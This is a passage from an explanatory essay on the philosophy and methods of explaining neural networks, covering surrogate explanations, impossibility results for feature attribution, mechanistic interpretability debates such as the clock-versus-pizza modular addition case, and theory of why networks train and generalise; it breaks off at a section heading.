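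Adding a separate curve for each input can fail when the inputs combine. In the floor-area model, no curve for length *x* added to a curve for width *y* will equal the area, because area is length times width. But an engineer can predict the logarithm of the area instead, which is exactly log *x* + log *y*. Similarly, when Rudin helped to predict electrical failures in New York, switching algorithms on the same data made a difference of at most 1 per cent. The large improvements came from understanding the results and preparing the data better.

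Her case is weaker for images. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can read the final sum, but most of the computation before it still happens in ordinary network layers. Someone who wants to understand a large language model has no readable model of similar ability to use instead.

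Räz agrees that readable models are preferable wherever they perform as well as opaque ones. Where they are less accurate, he points out that they also lose factivity, because they capture the world less well. Switching models also doesn't help people who want an explanation of the old one. If a lender replaces its network with a readable formula this year, the formula can't explain why the network refused an applicant last year.

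### Idealisation in science and in explainable AI

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them to scientific models, which often contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules didn't attract each other, though they do. A more complicated equation accounts for the attraction, but a student who learns the simple law still gains some understanding of why pressure rises when someone heats a sealed container.

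Fleisher accepts that LIME calculates something different from the network and sometimes gives a different output, but argues that it can still give people understanding. A false assumption can make a model simple enough to use, or mark a factor as unimportant by setting it to zero, as the ideal gas law does with attraction between molecules. It can also remove something important to make a different pattern easier to see. For example, vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find food, and biologists explain this with a model of infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the model makes it easier to see that sharing food is beneficial in the long run.

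The comparison with science only works under certain conditions. Fleisher himself says simplicity isn't enough, since anyone can invent a simple model that is wrong. The surrogate also has to predict the network's outputs well in the cases it is meant to cover, and the pattern it shows has to be one the network really follows. People also need to know where the surrogate stops working, as physicists do with the gas law.

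The comparison is least convincing for factors set to zero. A physicist knows that the zero in the gas law is false and why it usually does no harm. An applicant whose explanation doesn't mention her savings will probably conclude that they made no difference, but LIME may have left them out only because it was limited to, say, ten features.

Fleisher concedes that popular explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that successful uses may still be rare. He claims only that surrogates can in principle provide understanding. Páez made a similar point with subway maps. The claim seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good one.

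*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) asks for *bounded factivity*, which means truth within openly stated limits. Like Zachary Lipton, Oh compares explanations of models to the reasons people give for their own decisions. Studies have found that what experts pay attention to often differs from what they report, but people trust the experts anyway because of their good record. That kind of record is a good reason to rely on a model's outputs, as Durán would, but not to believe an explanation of them. If anything, the studies are a reason to be more suspicious of the experts' explanations.

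Oh argues more convincingly that scientists can use an explanation to generate hypotheses, which they then test. If an explanation suggests that a network diagnoses a disease from a particular marker, researchers can study that marker in patients. They may learn something about the disease even if the explanation was wrong about the network. Oh limits this defence to models used for scientific prediction, and excludes methods that do no better than chance. The defence offers little to a loan applicant, who wants to know about the program itself.

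### What the explanation is supposed to be true to

Another philosopher, David Watson, argues that people who demand faithful explanations often fail to say whether they mean faithful to the model or to the world. Suppose a program diagnoses a man with a rare disease, and would not have done so if his heart rate had been lower. That may correctly explain the program's output. But his heart rate may be only a sign of whatever causes the disease, and in a real body it might not be able to change while everything else stays the same.

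The choice can change the numbers in an explanation. The toy lender's refused applicant scored 8 points below average, and Shapley values attributed −2 of this to her income and −6 to her missed payments. Suppose the lender also records savings, which its formula doesn't use, and that applicants' savings rise and fall exactly with their incomes. If the software varies each input independently, it attributes 0 to savings. If it accounts for the correlation, and missed payments are unrelated to income and savings, it attributes −1 to income and −1 to savings.

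Both calculations are correct, because the 0 describes the program, which never uses savings, and the −1 describes the population of applicants, among whom savings predict the score as well as income does. Watson recommends the first approach for auditing a model and the second for using a model to learn about the world. An auditor who used the second might wrongly accuse the lender of penalising low savings, a mistake like the one Rudin thinks ProPublica made about race.

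Varying inputs independently also creates impossible cases. To measure how much a medical model relies on pregnancy, for instance, the software may run the model on records of pregnant men. The training data contains no such records, so the model's errors on them may make pregnancy look more important than it is for real patients.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

An explanation can mislead even people who only want to know about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions of the inputs add up to the difference between the output and an average or baseline output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole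 model. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

Suppose two programs, A and B, score applicants on income alone. Both give 7 points to the average applicant, who earns 50,000, and 9 points to a woman who earns 60,000. Any complete method must attribute +2 to her income in both programs, because income is the only input. But A's score keeps rising with income, while B's peaks at 55,000 and then falls. A pay rise would raise her score in A and lower it in B, and she can't tell from the +2 which program scored her.

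The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, then any contribution is compatible with any behaviour near the case. Suppose someone uses the contribution to guess whether raising an input would help. The success rate they can guarantee for models where it helps and the rate they can guarantee for models where it hurts add up to at most 100 per cent. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with 50 per cent for each kind of model.

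This result concerns the worst case, which might never occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether small changes to the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, as did other methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

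Someone who knows the averages can recover a linear model's weights exactly from its attributions. The applicant's income was 1 below average and contributed −2, so the weight on income must be −2 ÷ −1 = 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that correlated inputs can cause trouble even in very simple models, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of inputs instead. Grouping suits the floor-area model, because the missing corner belongs to length and width together.

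Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered cases to find out. In their example, the model has ten features and its output can't change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 per cent, detecting such an effect over 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method quickly becomes impractical for broader questions.

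### Testing whether a distortion matters

Researchers can also test a surrogate by running the model. They state a question and the range of cases it covers, answer it with the surrogate, and check the answer against the model on cases from across that range. A distortion is acceptable for that question if correcting it would not change the answer.

Here is the test for the formula 6 + 3(*x* − 2) + 2(*y* − 3), which explains the area of the 2 by 3 room:

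| Question | Answer from the formula | True answer | Is the distortion acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which adds more area to this room, 10 cm of length or 10 cm of width? | Length (0.3 against 0.2) | Length (0.3 against 0.2) | Yes |
| What is the area at 2.1 by 3.1, to one decimal place? | 6.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| What is the area at 4 by 5? | 16 | 20 | No |
| Does the effect of extra length depend on the width? | No | Yes | No, even for tiny changes |
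| Does the model add or multiply? | It adds | It multiplies | No |

The formula always leaves out the same corner, so whether it is a good explanation depends on the question being asked. A high overall score for fit wouldn't settle the matter, because the formula is almost perfect for rooms close to 2 by 3 but still wrong about whether length and width interact.

The last question is also harder to test than the others, because checking how a network calculates something requires evidence from inside the network.

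A loan applicant usually can't run the lender's program, so the lender would have to test the explanation and report the result. The lender can check the claim "An extra 5,000 of income would have got you this loan, if nothing else changed" by running the program once. If the lender's letter instead gives weights from a surrogate model, it should state how large a change the weights cover and how often the surrogate's decision differed from the program's within that range.

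## How to tell whether an explanation describes the mechanism a network uses

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a trained network calculates its outputs, using evidence from inside the network. Researchers try to find the parts that produce the network's behaviour and work out how those parts interact.

### Separate answers and whole systems

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that most work on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods, such as LIME or counterfactual explanations, and match each one to people who have a use for it. These methods can answer the questions they were made for, but Kästner and Crook think that no number of such answers can explain how the whole system works. Without that knowledge, it is hard to predict what the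 system will do in untested situations.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on it. A heatmap could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict the mistake. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be deadly.

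Kästner and Crook take Chris Olah and colleagues' study of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a model of how to do better. Olah's team found a *circuit*, a group of connected neurons that work together, which detects curves. It spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. They studied it in several steps:

1. For each neuron, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and they grouped neurons with similar images.
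2. They traced the connections back towards the input. Simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines and rough curves combine into curves.
3. They tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills, in case the neurons were really detecting particular curved objects.
4. They built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights as their explanation said, and compared it with the original. The two responded very similarly.

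The last step is especially convincing, because the hand-built detector would probably have failed if the explanation had left out something essential.

However, the curve circuit is also only a piece of InceptionV1, and someone who understands it perfectly still can't say how the network tells a husky from a wolf. Kästner and Crook have shown that some pieces are much more informative than a heatmap, but that is not quite the knowledge of the whole network that they ask for. They respond to a related worry about the size of models like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by pointing out that the same patterns often recur within a network and that a fairly abstract description may be enough. They also admit that this research is slow and expensive, and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high.

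### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define what such research aims to find. A network that does well on new data must have learned some structure from its training data. They think its internal steps from input to output therefore form an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the idealised version of this explanation the network's *ur-explanation*.

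One definition of mechanistic interpretability is the study of explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger software system around it. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, follow the causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

The most important definition for testing is *explanatory faithfulness*, which is how closely the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own over some set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness does not guarantee this. In Hupkes and colleagues' study of bracketed sums, both methods of computing the sums gave the right outputs but implied different intermediate values.

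Halfway through a sum, a network contains a long list of activations, not a literal number 6, and somebody has to decide which patterns of activation count as a 6. So nobody can measure how faithful an explanation is without choosing a way to translate between the network and the explanation.

People may also be unable to understand a faithful explanation, because a network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which no human could ever grasp. In their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", they conjecture that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of such systems (the strong version) or most of it (the weak version). Both versions apply only to systems within a complexity limit that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

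They argue only that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if even the weak version of the principle is false, which is a reason to want the principle to be true but not evidence that it is. Kästner and Crook are optimistic because biologists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things. But the best-understood circuits so far are in small networks or in parts of networks that researchers picked because they looked tractable, so these circuits are weak evidence about the rest.

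### Two ways to add on a circle

Addition *modulo p* means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. For example, with *p* = 12, 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1, which is why a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with *p* = 59 and concluded that different networks had learned different methods. Both methods begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. With *p* = 7, each step is 360 ÷ 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7.

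The *clock* adds the angles. The total is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after a full turn, and that is the position of 2. It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7),

which is highest when *c* is at exactly the angle the clock has reached.

The *pizza* averages the two points instead. In coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43), so the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), inside the circle. The other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 + 1 and 3 + 6, have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. (The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.) The score for each answer is

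|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Possible answer *c* | Clock, for 5 + 4 or 3 + 6 | Pizza, for 5 + 4 | Pizza, for 3 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **0.22** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
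| 5 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

Both methods give 2 every time, but the pizza method gives 2 a much smaller lead for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. A real network can make up for this with a second circle that has different spacing. If each step were two sevenths of a turn, 3 and 6 would be neighbours and the first factor would rise from 0.22 to 0.90. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

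This weakness helps tell the methods apart, because the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b* in the pizza but not in the clock. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much that score varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varies among all pairs. The result, which they call *distance irrelevance*, should be low for a pizza and higher for a clock. It was 0.17 for one of their networks and 0.85 for another.

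The second measure compares how a network responds to a small change in the point for *a* with how it responds to the same change in the point for *b*. A network that averages the points will respond identically to both. The clock has to multiply coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, so it will usually respond differently. On a scale where 1 means that the responses always agree, an ideal clock would score cos(2π/7) ≈ 0.62 for 5 + 4. The two real networks averaged 0.99 and 0.33 over a sample of sums.

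The difference between the networks seemed to make sense because the apparent clock had ordinary *attention*, a part of the network that can multiply one input by another, while the apparent pizza had a fixed version that can't.

### Whether there are really two mechanisms

Two later papers from a largely shared group of researchers dispute that these are separate mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be found from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a range of possible answers, and the correct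 answer is where the ranges overlap.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and say that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, including a supposed clock, and looked at the neurons just after the attention step. They studied all the neurons that respond to the same circle together, rather than one at a time. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, more than 99 per cent of the variation in these neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc. The pizza predicts a disc because midpoints fall all over the inside of the circle, whereas the clock predicts points only on the rim.

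They also give a mathematical argument. The input to each of these neurons is very nearly a wave that depends on *a* plus a wave that depends on *b*. If the two waves are shifted by the same amount, the neurons together carry exactly the sum of the two points, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons carry both points separately, and neither case produces a clock.

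This is better evidence about the mechanism than distance irrelevance or the nudging test, because both use only the network's scores and how those scores respond to changes. The two networks differ on those measures, so something about them must be different. But a measure designed to distinguish a clock from a pizza will classify every network as one or the other, even if the real difference is something else.

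These networks are tiny and do a task that people understand completely, yet it took two and a half years for the first interpretation to face this challenge. Explanations of much larger networks are unlikely to be more secure.

### Reasons to prefer one explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a similar conflict. Two research groups had explained how the same model does the same task, and their mechanisms contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want better grounds for choosing than personal taste, so they list *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include:

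- *Accuracy*: it fits the data researchers already have.
- *Fruitfulness*: it also fits data they collect later.
- *Unification*: it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate.
- *Simplicity*, which could mean that it mentions few things, is short to write down, or needs only a short program to generate it.
- *Being hard to vary*: any small change to it makes it less accurate, or more complex without enough gain in accuracy.

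The pizza shows why the last of these is useful. The clock formula accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores when researchers isolate one of its circles. Someone could improve the fit by adding a correction for each distance between *a* and *b*. With *p* = 7, the corrections would be 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The corrected clock would fit as well as the pizza, but it would be longer, and its corrections could have been any other numbers, whereas in the pizza they follow from averaging the points.

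Simplicity is a less reliable guide, because training doesn't necessarily produce a simple network. Besides its three main circles, Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had three more that got only 16.7 per cent of sums right on their own and contributed little to its final answers. The simplest explanation of those answers would leave these three out, even though they are part of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four research methods against their list. Circuits do well on accuracy but badly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. The best-rated method, *compact proofs*, turns an explanation into a proof that the model will be right at least a certain share of the time. With *p* = 59, anyone can prove this by running the model on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly as high a share with less computation.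 Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

### When too many explanations fit

Sometimes no explanatory virtue favors one explanation over another. Suppose the toy lender replaced its formula with a network that has two branches. Each branch calculates 2*x* − 3*m*, and the network approves the loan if the higher of the two scores is at least 0. An engineer removes the right branch, finds that every decision stays the same, and concludes that the left branch is the mechanism. A colleague removes the left branch and concludes that the right branch is the mechanism. Their explanations are equally accurate and equally simple, but each leaves out a branch that the network uses.

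Real networks often have this kind of redundancy. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even after they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts.

The engineers could settle their disagreement with a better experiment. If they raised the right branch's score to 5 for a refused applicant, the network would approve her, which would show that the right branch matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing redundancy in this way, by testing the network further with more targeted interventions.

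These cases cast doubt on an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosophy of science. They say it would be close to a miracle for an explanation to predict a network's activity at every layer, including under interventions, without roughly matching the ur-explanation, which they take to be unique. This is reasonable if wrong explanations rarely pass such tests, but how often they pass depends on how much freedom researchers have in translating between the explanation and the network.

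### How to match an algorithm to a network

Many researchers do this translation with *causal abstraction*. Under this approach, a network carries out an algorithm if changes to parts of the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to steps of the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of symbols and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "yes" for two squares and two stars, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a moon. It is "no" for two squares and a star with a moon.

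An obvious algorithm first records whether the first pair matches (*B*₁), then whether the second pair matches (*B*₂), and says "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it with two squares as the first pair and a star and a moon as the second. They then replace the activity they think represents *B*₂ with activity from a run in which the second pair matched. If they are right, the network should now say "yes". The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is called *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

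In one network that had learned the task, no group of neurons represented *B*₂ on its own, but researchers found it after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity. Such a rotation is a simple, *linear* transformation.

More complicated translations are harder to accept. Suppose a program records whether the first pair matches (*D*₁) and then computes the final answer (*D*₂) directly from all four symbols, without ever storing whether the second pair matches. The second pair matches exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, so someone could define *B*₂ as "*D*₁ and *D*₂ agree" and say that the program follows the original algorithm.

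Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for its task if they may use any translation they like. Roughly, the network has to give the right outputs, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and lose no information between layers. If no information is lost, every input produces a different pattern of activity, so a complicated enough translation can work out the input from the pattern and then do the algorithm's calculations itself.

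Sutter and colleagues also tried this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". The models couldn't do it, yet the researchers found translations with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

Allowing only linear translations would avoid this result, but it would also miss information stored in non-linear ways, and there is good evidence that some networks store information like this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. However, they found that as training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the translation may therefore indicate how much of the computation the network itself does, even if there is no natural cutoff.

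Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even say that a network implements an algorithm under a very contrived translation, because people can use the translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every such claim is a good explanation. People almost always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, not just what it does in a fixed list of cases.

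In the task with pairs, researchers could fit a translation using squares and stars and then try it on arrows that point up or down. If the network compares each pair, the same translation should find *B*₂. If the translation did all the comparing itself, we would have no reason to expect the right results on symbols it wasn't fitted to. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which finding an algorithm's steps inside a model, using only linear translations, helped predict how well the model would do on variants of a task.

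This seems to be the right test for an explanation meant to help someone understand a network. The translations for random models would fail it, or at least those that had only memorised their examples would. But it would not help the two engineers with the two-branched network, because both of their explanations are also right about every new applicant.

### Results from networks that have learned nothing

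Random networks are also useful as a routine check, because an analysis can find patterns where none exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about 1 in 20 unrelated comparisons will look significant, so 200 comparisons produce around ten false discoveries.

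*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with the language model BERT after giving it random weights. It reports that several aspects of the network's activity correlated significantly with whether a sentence from a film review was positive. A simple classifier trained on that activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because it may reflect real information about the input. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a classifier can predict sentiment by learning that "wonderful" usually appears in positive reviews, even though the network itself doesn't compute sentiment.

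In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image networks and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. Such maps may mostly show the outlines of objects in the picture, which don't depend on what the network has learned. More recently, other researchers found seemingly meaningful features in random networks using *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into a large number of features, few of them active at once.

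The obvious precaution is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. This needn't take much compute. With 20 random copies, if training made no difference to the result, the probability that the trained network would show a stronger result than every copy is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Researchers can also randomise only one part of the network, or use a copy from early in training, depending on what they want to rule out.

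*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, and the pizza network illustrates why. The clock formula accounted for three quarters of the variation in that network's scores, presumably far more than it would in a random network, so it would easily pass the check despite being the wrong formula. Passing shows that an explanation has captured something the network learned, but other explanations may capture the same thing.

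The paper therefore recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. If several explanations then do equally well, researchers should report them all. Once researchers have made these three choices, the network alone determines which explanations are best.

### Choosing what to look at

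Researchers usually choose whether to study neurons, features or circuits before running any of these tests, and then describe the mechanism in those terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating this choice as a hypothesis. Researchers who look for interesting neurons will often find some, but this doesn't show that the network's behaviour depends on individual neurons.

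Neuroscientists can still read off what task an animal is doing from its prefrontal cortex after they exclude every neuron that responds selectively to that task, so the information must be spread over many cells. In artificial networks, how selectively a neuron responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters, but researchers have also found single neurons that respond to a recognisable object and change the network's behaviour when altered.

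Hu and colleagues recommend checking the levels above and below the one being studied. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to faces should ask whether the network can still recognise faces from the rest of its activity. Someone who finds a pattern across thousands of neurons should ask whether a small circuit would be enough.

A successful intervention isn't enough to establish what a part does. When scientists suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird can't sing properly, but if they destroy that region permanently, its song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so scientists who ran only that experiment would overestimate the region's role. In artificial networks, later parts sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, which can lead them to underestimate its role. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state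 what operation they think a part performs and to predict which other quantities should and shouldn't change when they intervene on it.

The modular addition networks show why the choice of unit matters. Each neuron just after the attention step receives a wave for *a* plus a wave for *b*, and its input looks much the same in a supposed clock network as in a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues saw the disc only when they combined all the neurons that respond to the same circle.

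## Explaining why networks can be trained and why they generalise

Someone who knew exactly how one network adds modulo 59 still wouldn't know why so many other networks, with different designs and tasks, do well on data they have never seen. Räz calls answers to questions like this *theoretical explanations*. They are about whole classes of models, not a single output or a single network, so he expects them to be largely statistical or mathematical. He discusses three questions:

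- *Expressivity*: which functions can networks represent at all?
- *Optimisation*: why does training reach good weights instead of getting stuck at poor ones?
- *Generalisation*: why do networks with more weights than training examples do well on new examples?

### What networks can represent

Universal approximation theorems answer the first question. According to an early one, a network with enough artificial neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs.

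There is a simpler result for a finite set of examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with 2*n* + *d* weights can give any outputs at all for *n* different examples with *d* inputs each. Their proof places the examples at different points along a line. Each neuron outputs zero up to some point on the line and rises steadily after it. Suppose three examples sit at 1, 2 and 3 and should get the outputs 5, 0 and 7, and the neurons start to rise at 0, 1 and 2. Anyone can then work out the neurons' weights one at a time:

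1. At 1, only the first neuron is active, with a value of 1, so its weight must be 5.
2. At 2, the first neuron contributes 5 × 2 = 10. The second has a value of 1, so its weight must be −10.
3. At 3, the first two contribute 15 − 20 = −5. The third has a value of 1, so its weight must be 12.

Each additional example needs one more neuron, and there is always a weight for that neuron that fits the example. For 50,000 small colour pictures with 2,352 numbers each, 102,352 weights are enough to fit them all.

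Räz calls results like these *how-possibly explanations*, which show how something could come about without evidence that it did come about that way. The proof shows how a network could match any outputs, but nobody trains networks by solving for one weight after another, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find these weights. The early approximation theorems also needed the size of the network to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a network for photographs would be too large to build.

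### Why training doesn't get stuck

Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. This could get stuck at a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss but very different weights would give a much lower one. For most networks, no general theorem rules out such minima, yet training usually reaches a very low loss.

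A tiny network shows how this could happen. It multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and its only training example has input 1 and output 1. The loss, (*ab* − 1)², is zero when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is 1 halfway between those points, where both weights are 0. The loss therefore has two valleys with higher ground between them.

There is still no local minimum with positive loss where gradient descent could get stuck. The gradient is zero only where *ab* = 1, where the loss is zero, and at (0, 0). From (0, 0), a move to (0.1, −0.1) raises the loss to 1.02, but a move to (0.1, 0.1) lowers it to 0.98. Gradient descent with small steps will therefore reach zero loss from almost any starting point, though it would never leave (0, 0) if it started exactly there.

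Mathematicians have proved similar results for larger *linear networks*, which only multiply and add. Such a network can represent only weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it would be useless for recognising cats. Räz counts these results as how-possibly explanations too. A linear network behaves like a real one in this respect, and mathematicians understand why, but the real one may succeed for other reasons.

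An explanation like this could become an account of actual networks in at least two ways. Räz describes removing the idealisations step by step and proving the result again for deeper and non-linear networks. Another way is to derive a measurable prediction and test it on real networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a good example of this.

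When gradient descent moves through a valley with curvature *c* using steps of size *η*, each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηc*. With *η* = 0.1 and *c* = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With *c* = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away. The threshold between the two cases is *c* = 2/*η*, which is 20 here. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/*η* and stays there, without training breaking down.

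The explanation is that overshooting brings the curvature back down by pushing the weights towards flatter regions. In 2025, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published equations based on this idea that closely predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. This is much more than a how-possibly explanation, but it explains why training stays stable, not why it reaches a low loss. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why such simple methods are enough for such complicated networks. People often suggest that having so many weights makes training easy, but nobody has worked out in detail how.

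An idealised account may also hold for one stage of training but not another. If the initial weights are scaled in a certain way, an extremely wide network learns while each weight barely changes. Theorists can then treat its output as a linear function of the weights and accurately predict its error on new data. Most networks change much more during training, so the account describes them poorly. But Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it approximately describes fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model.

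### The random label experiment

Classical learning theory explains a model's good performance on new data by the limits on what the model can fit. If a model that can fit only a few patterns fits the training examples, it has probably found a real pattern. If the model could have fitted anything, fitting the training examples is no evidence that it will succeed on others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and ships. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on 50,000 of the pictures, or about 33 weights per picture. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network again in the same way.

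| Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the new pictures right. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network design, number of weights, images and training procedure, so none of these can explain on its own why the network did well in the first run and not in the second. This rules out explanations based on the standard measures of a model's flexibility, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also rules out explanations based on *uniform stability*, a measure of how much one example can affect the result of training, because that measure does not depend on the labels.

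The experiment also counts against *regularisation* (deliberate measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights) as an explanation of why networks generalise. The network reached the 85.75 per cent in the table without any regularisation, and 89.05 per cent with such a penalty and randomly cropped copies of the pictures, so regularisation helped but most of the success didn't depend on it. It mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy on new pictures fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without it, though that was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

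Networks took only slightly longer to train on random labels than on true ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reason networks are easy to train can't be the reason they generalise. Räz's second and third questions therefore need separate answers.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems state when good generalisation is guaranteed for every source of data. They don't imply that a flexible model will fail on a particular source, such as photographs.

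### One data point and two weights

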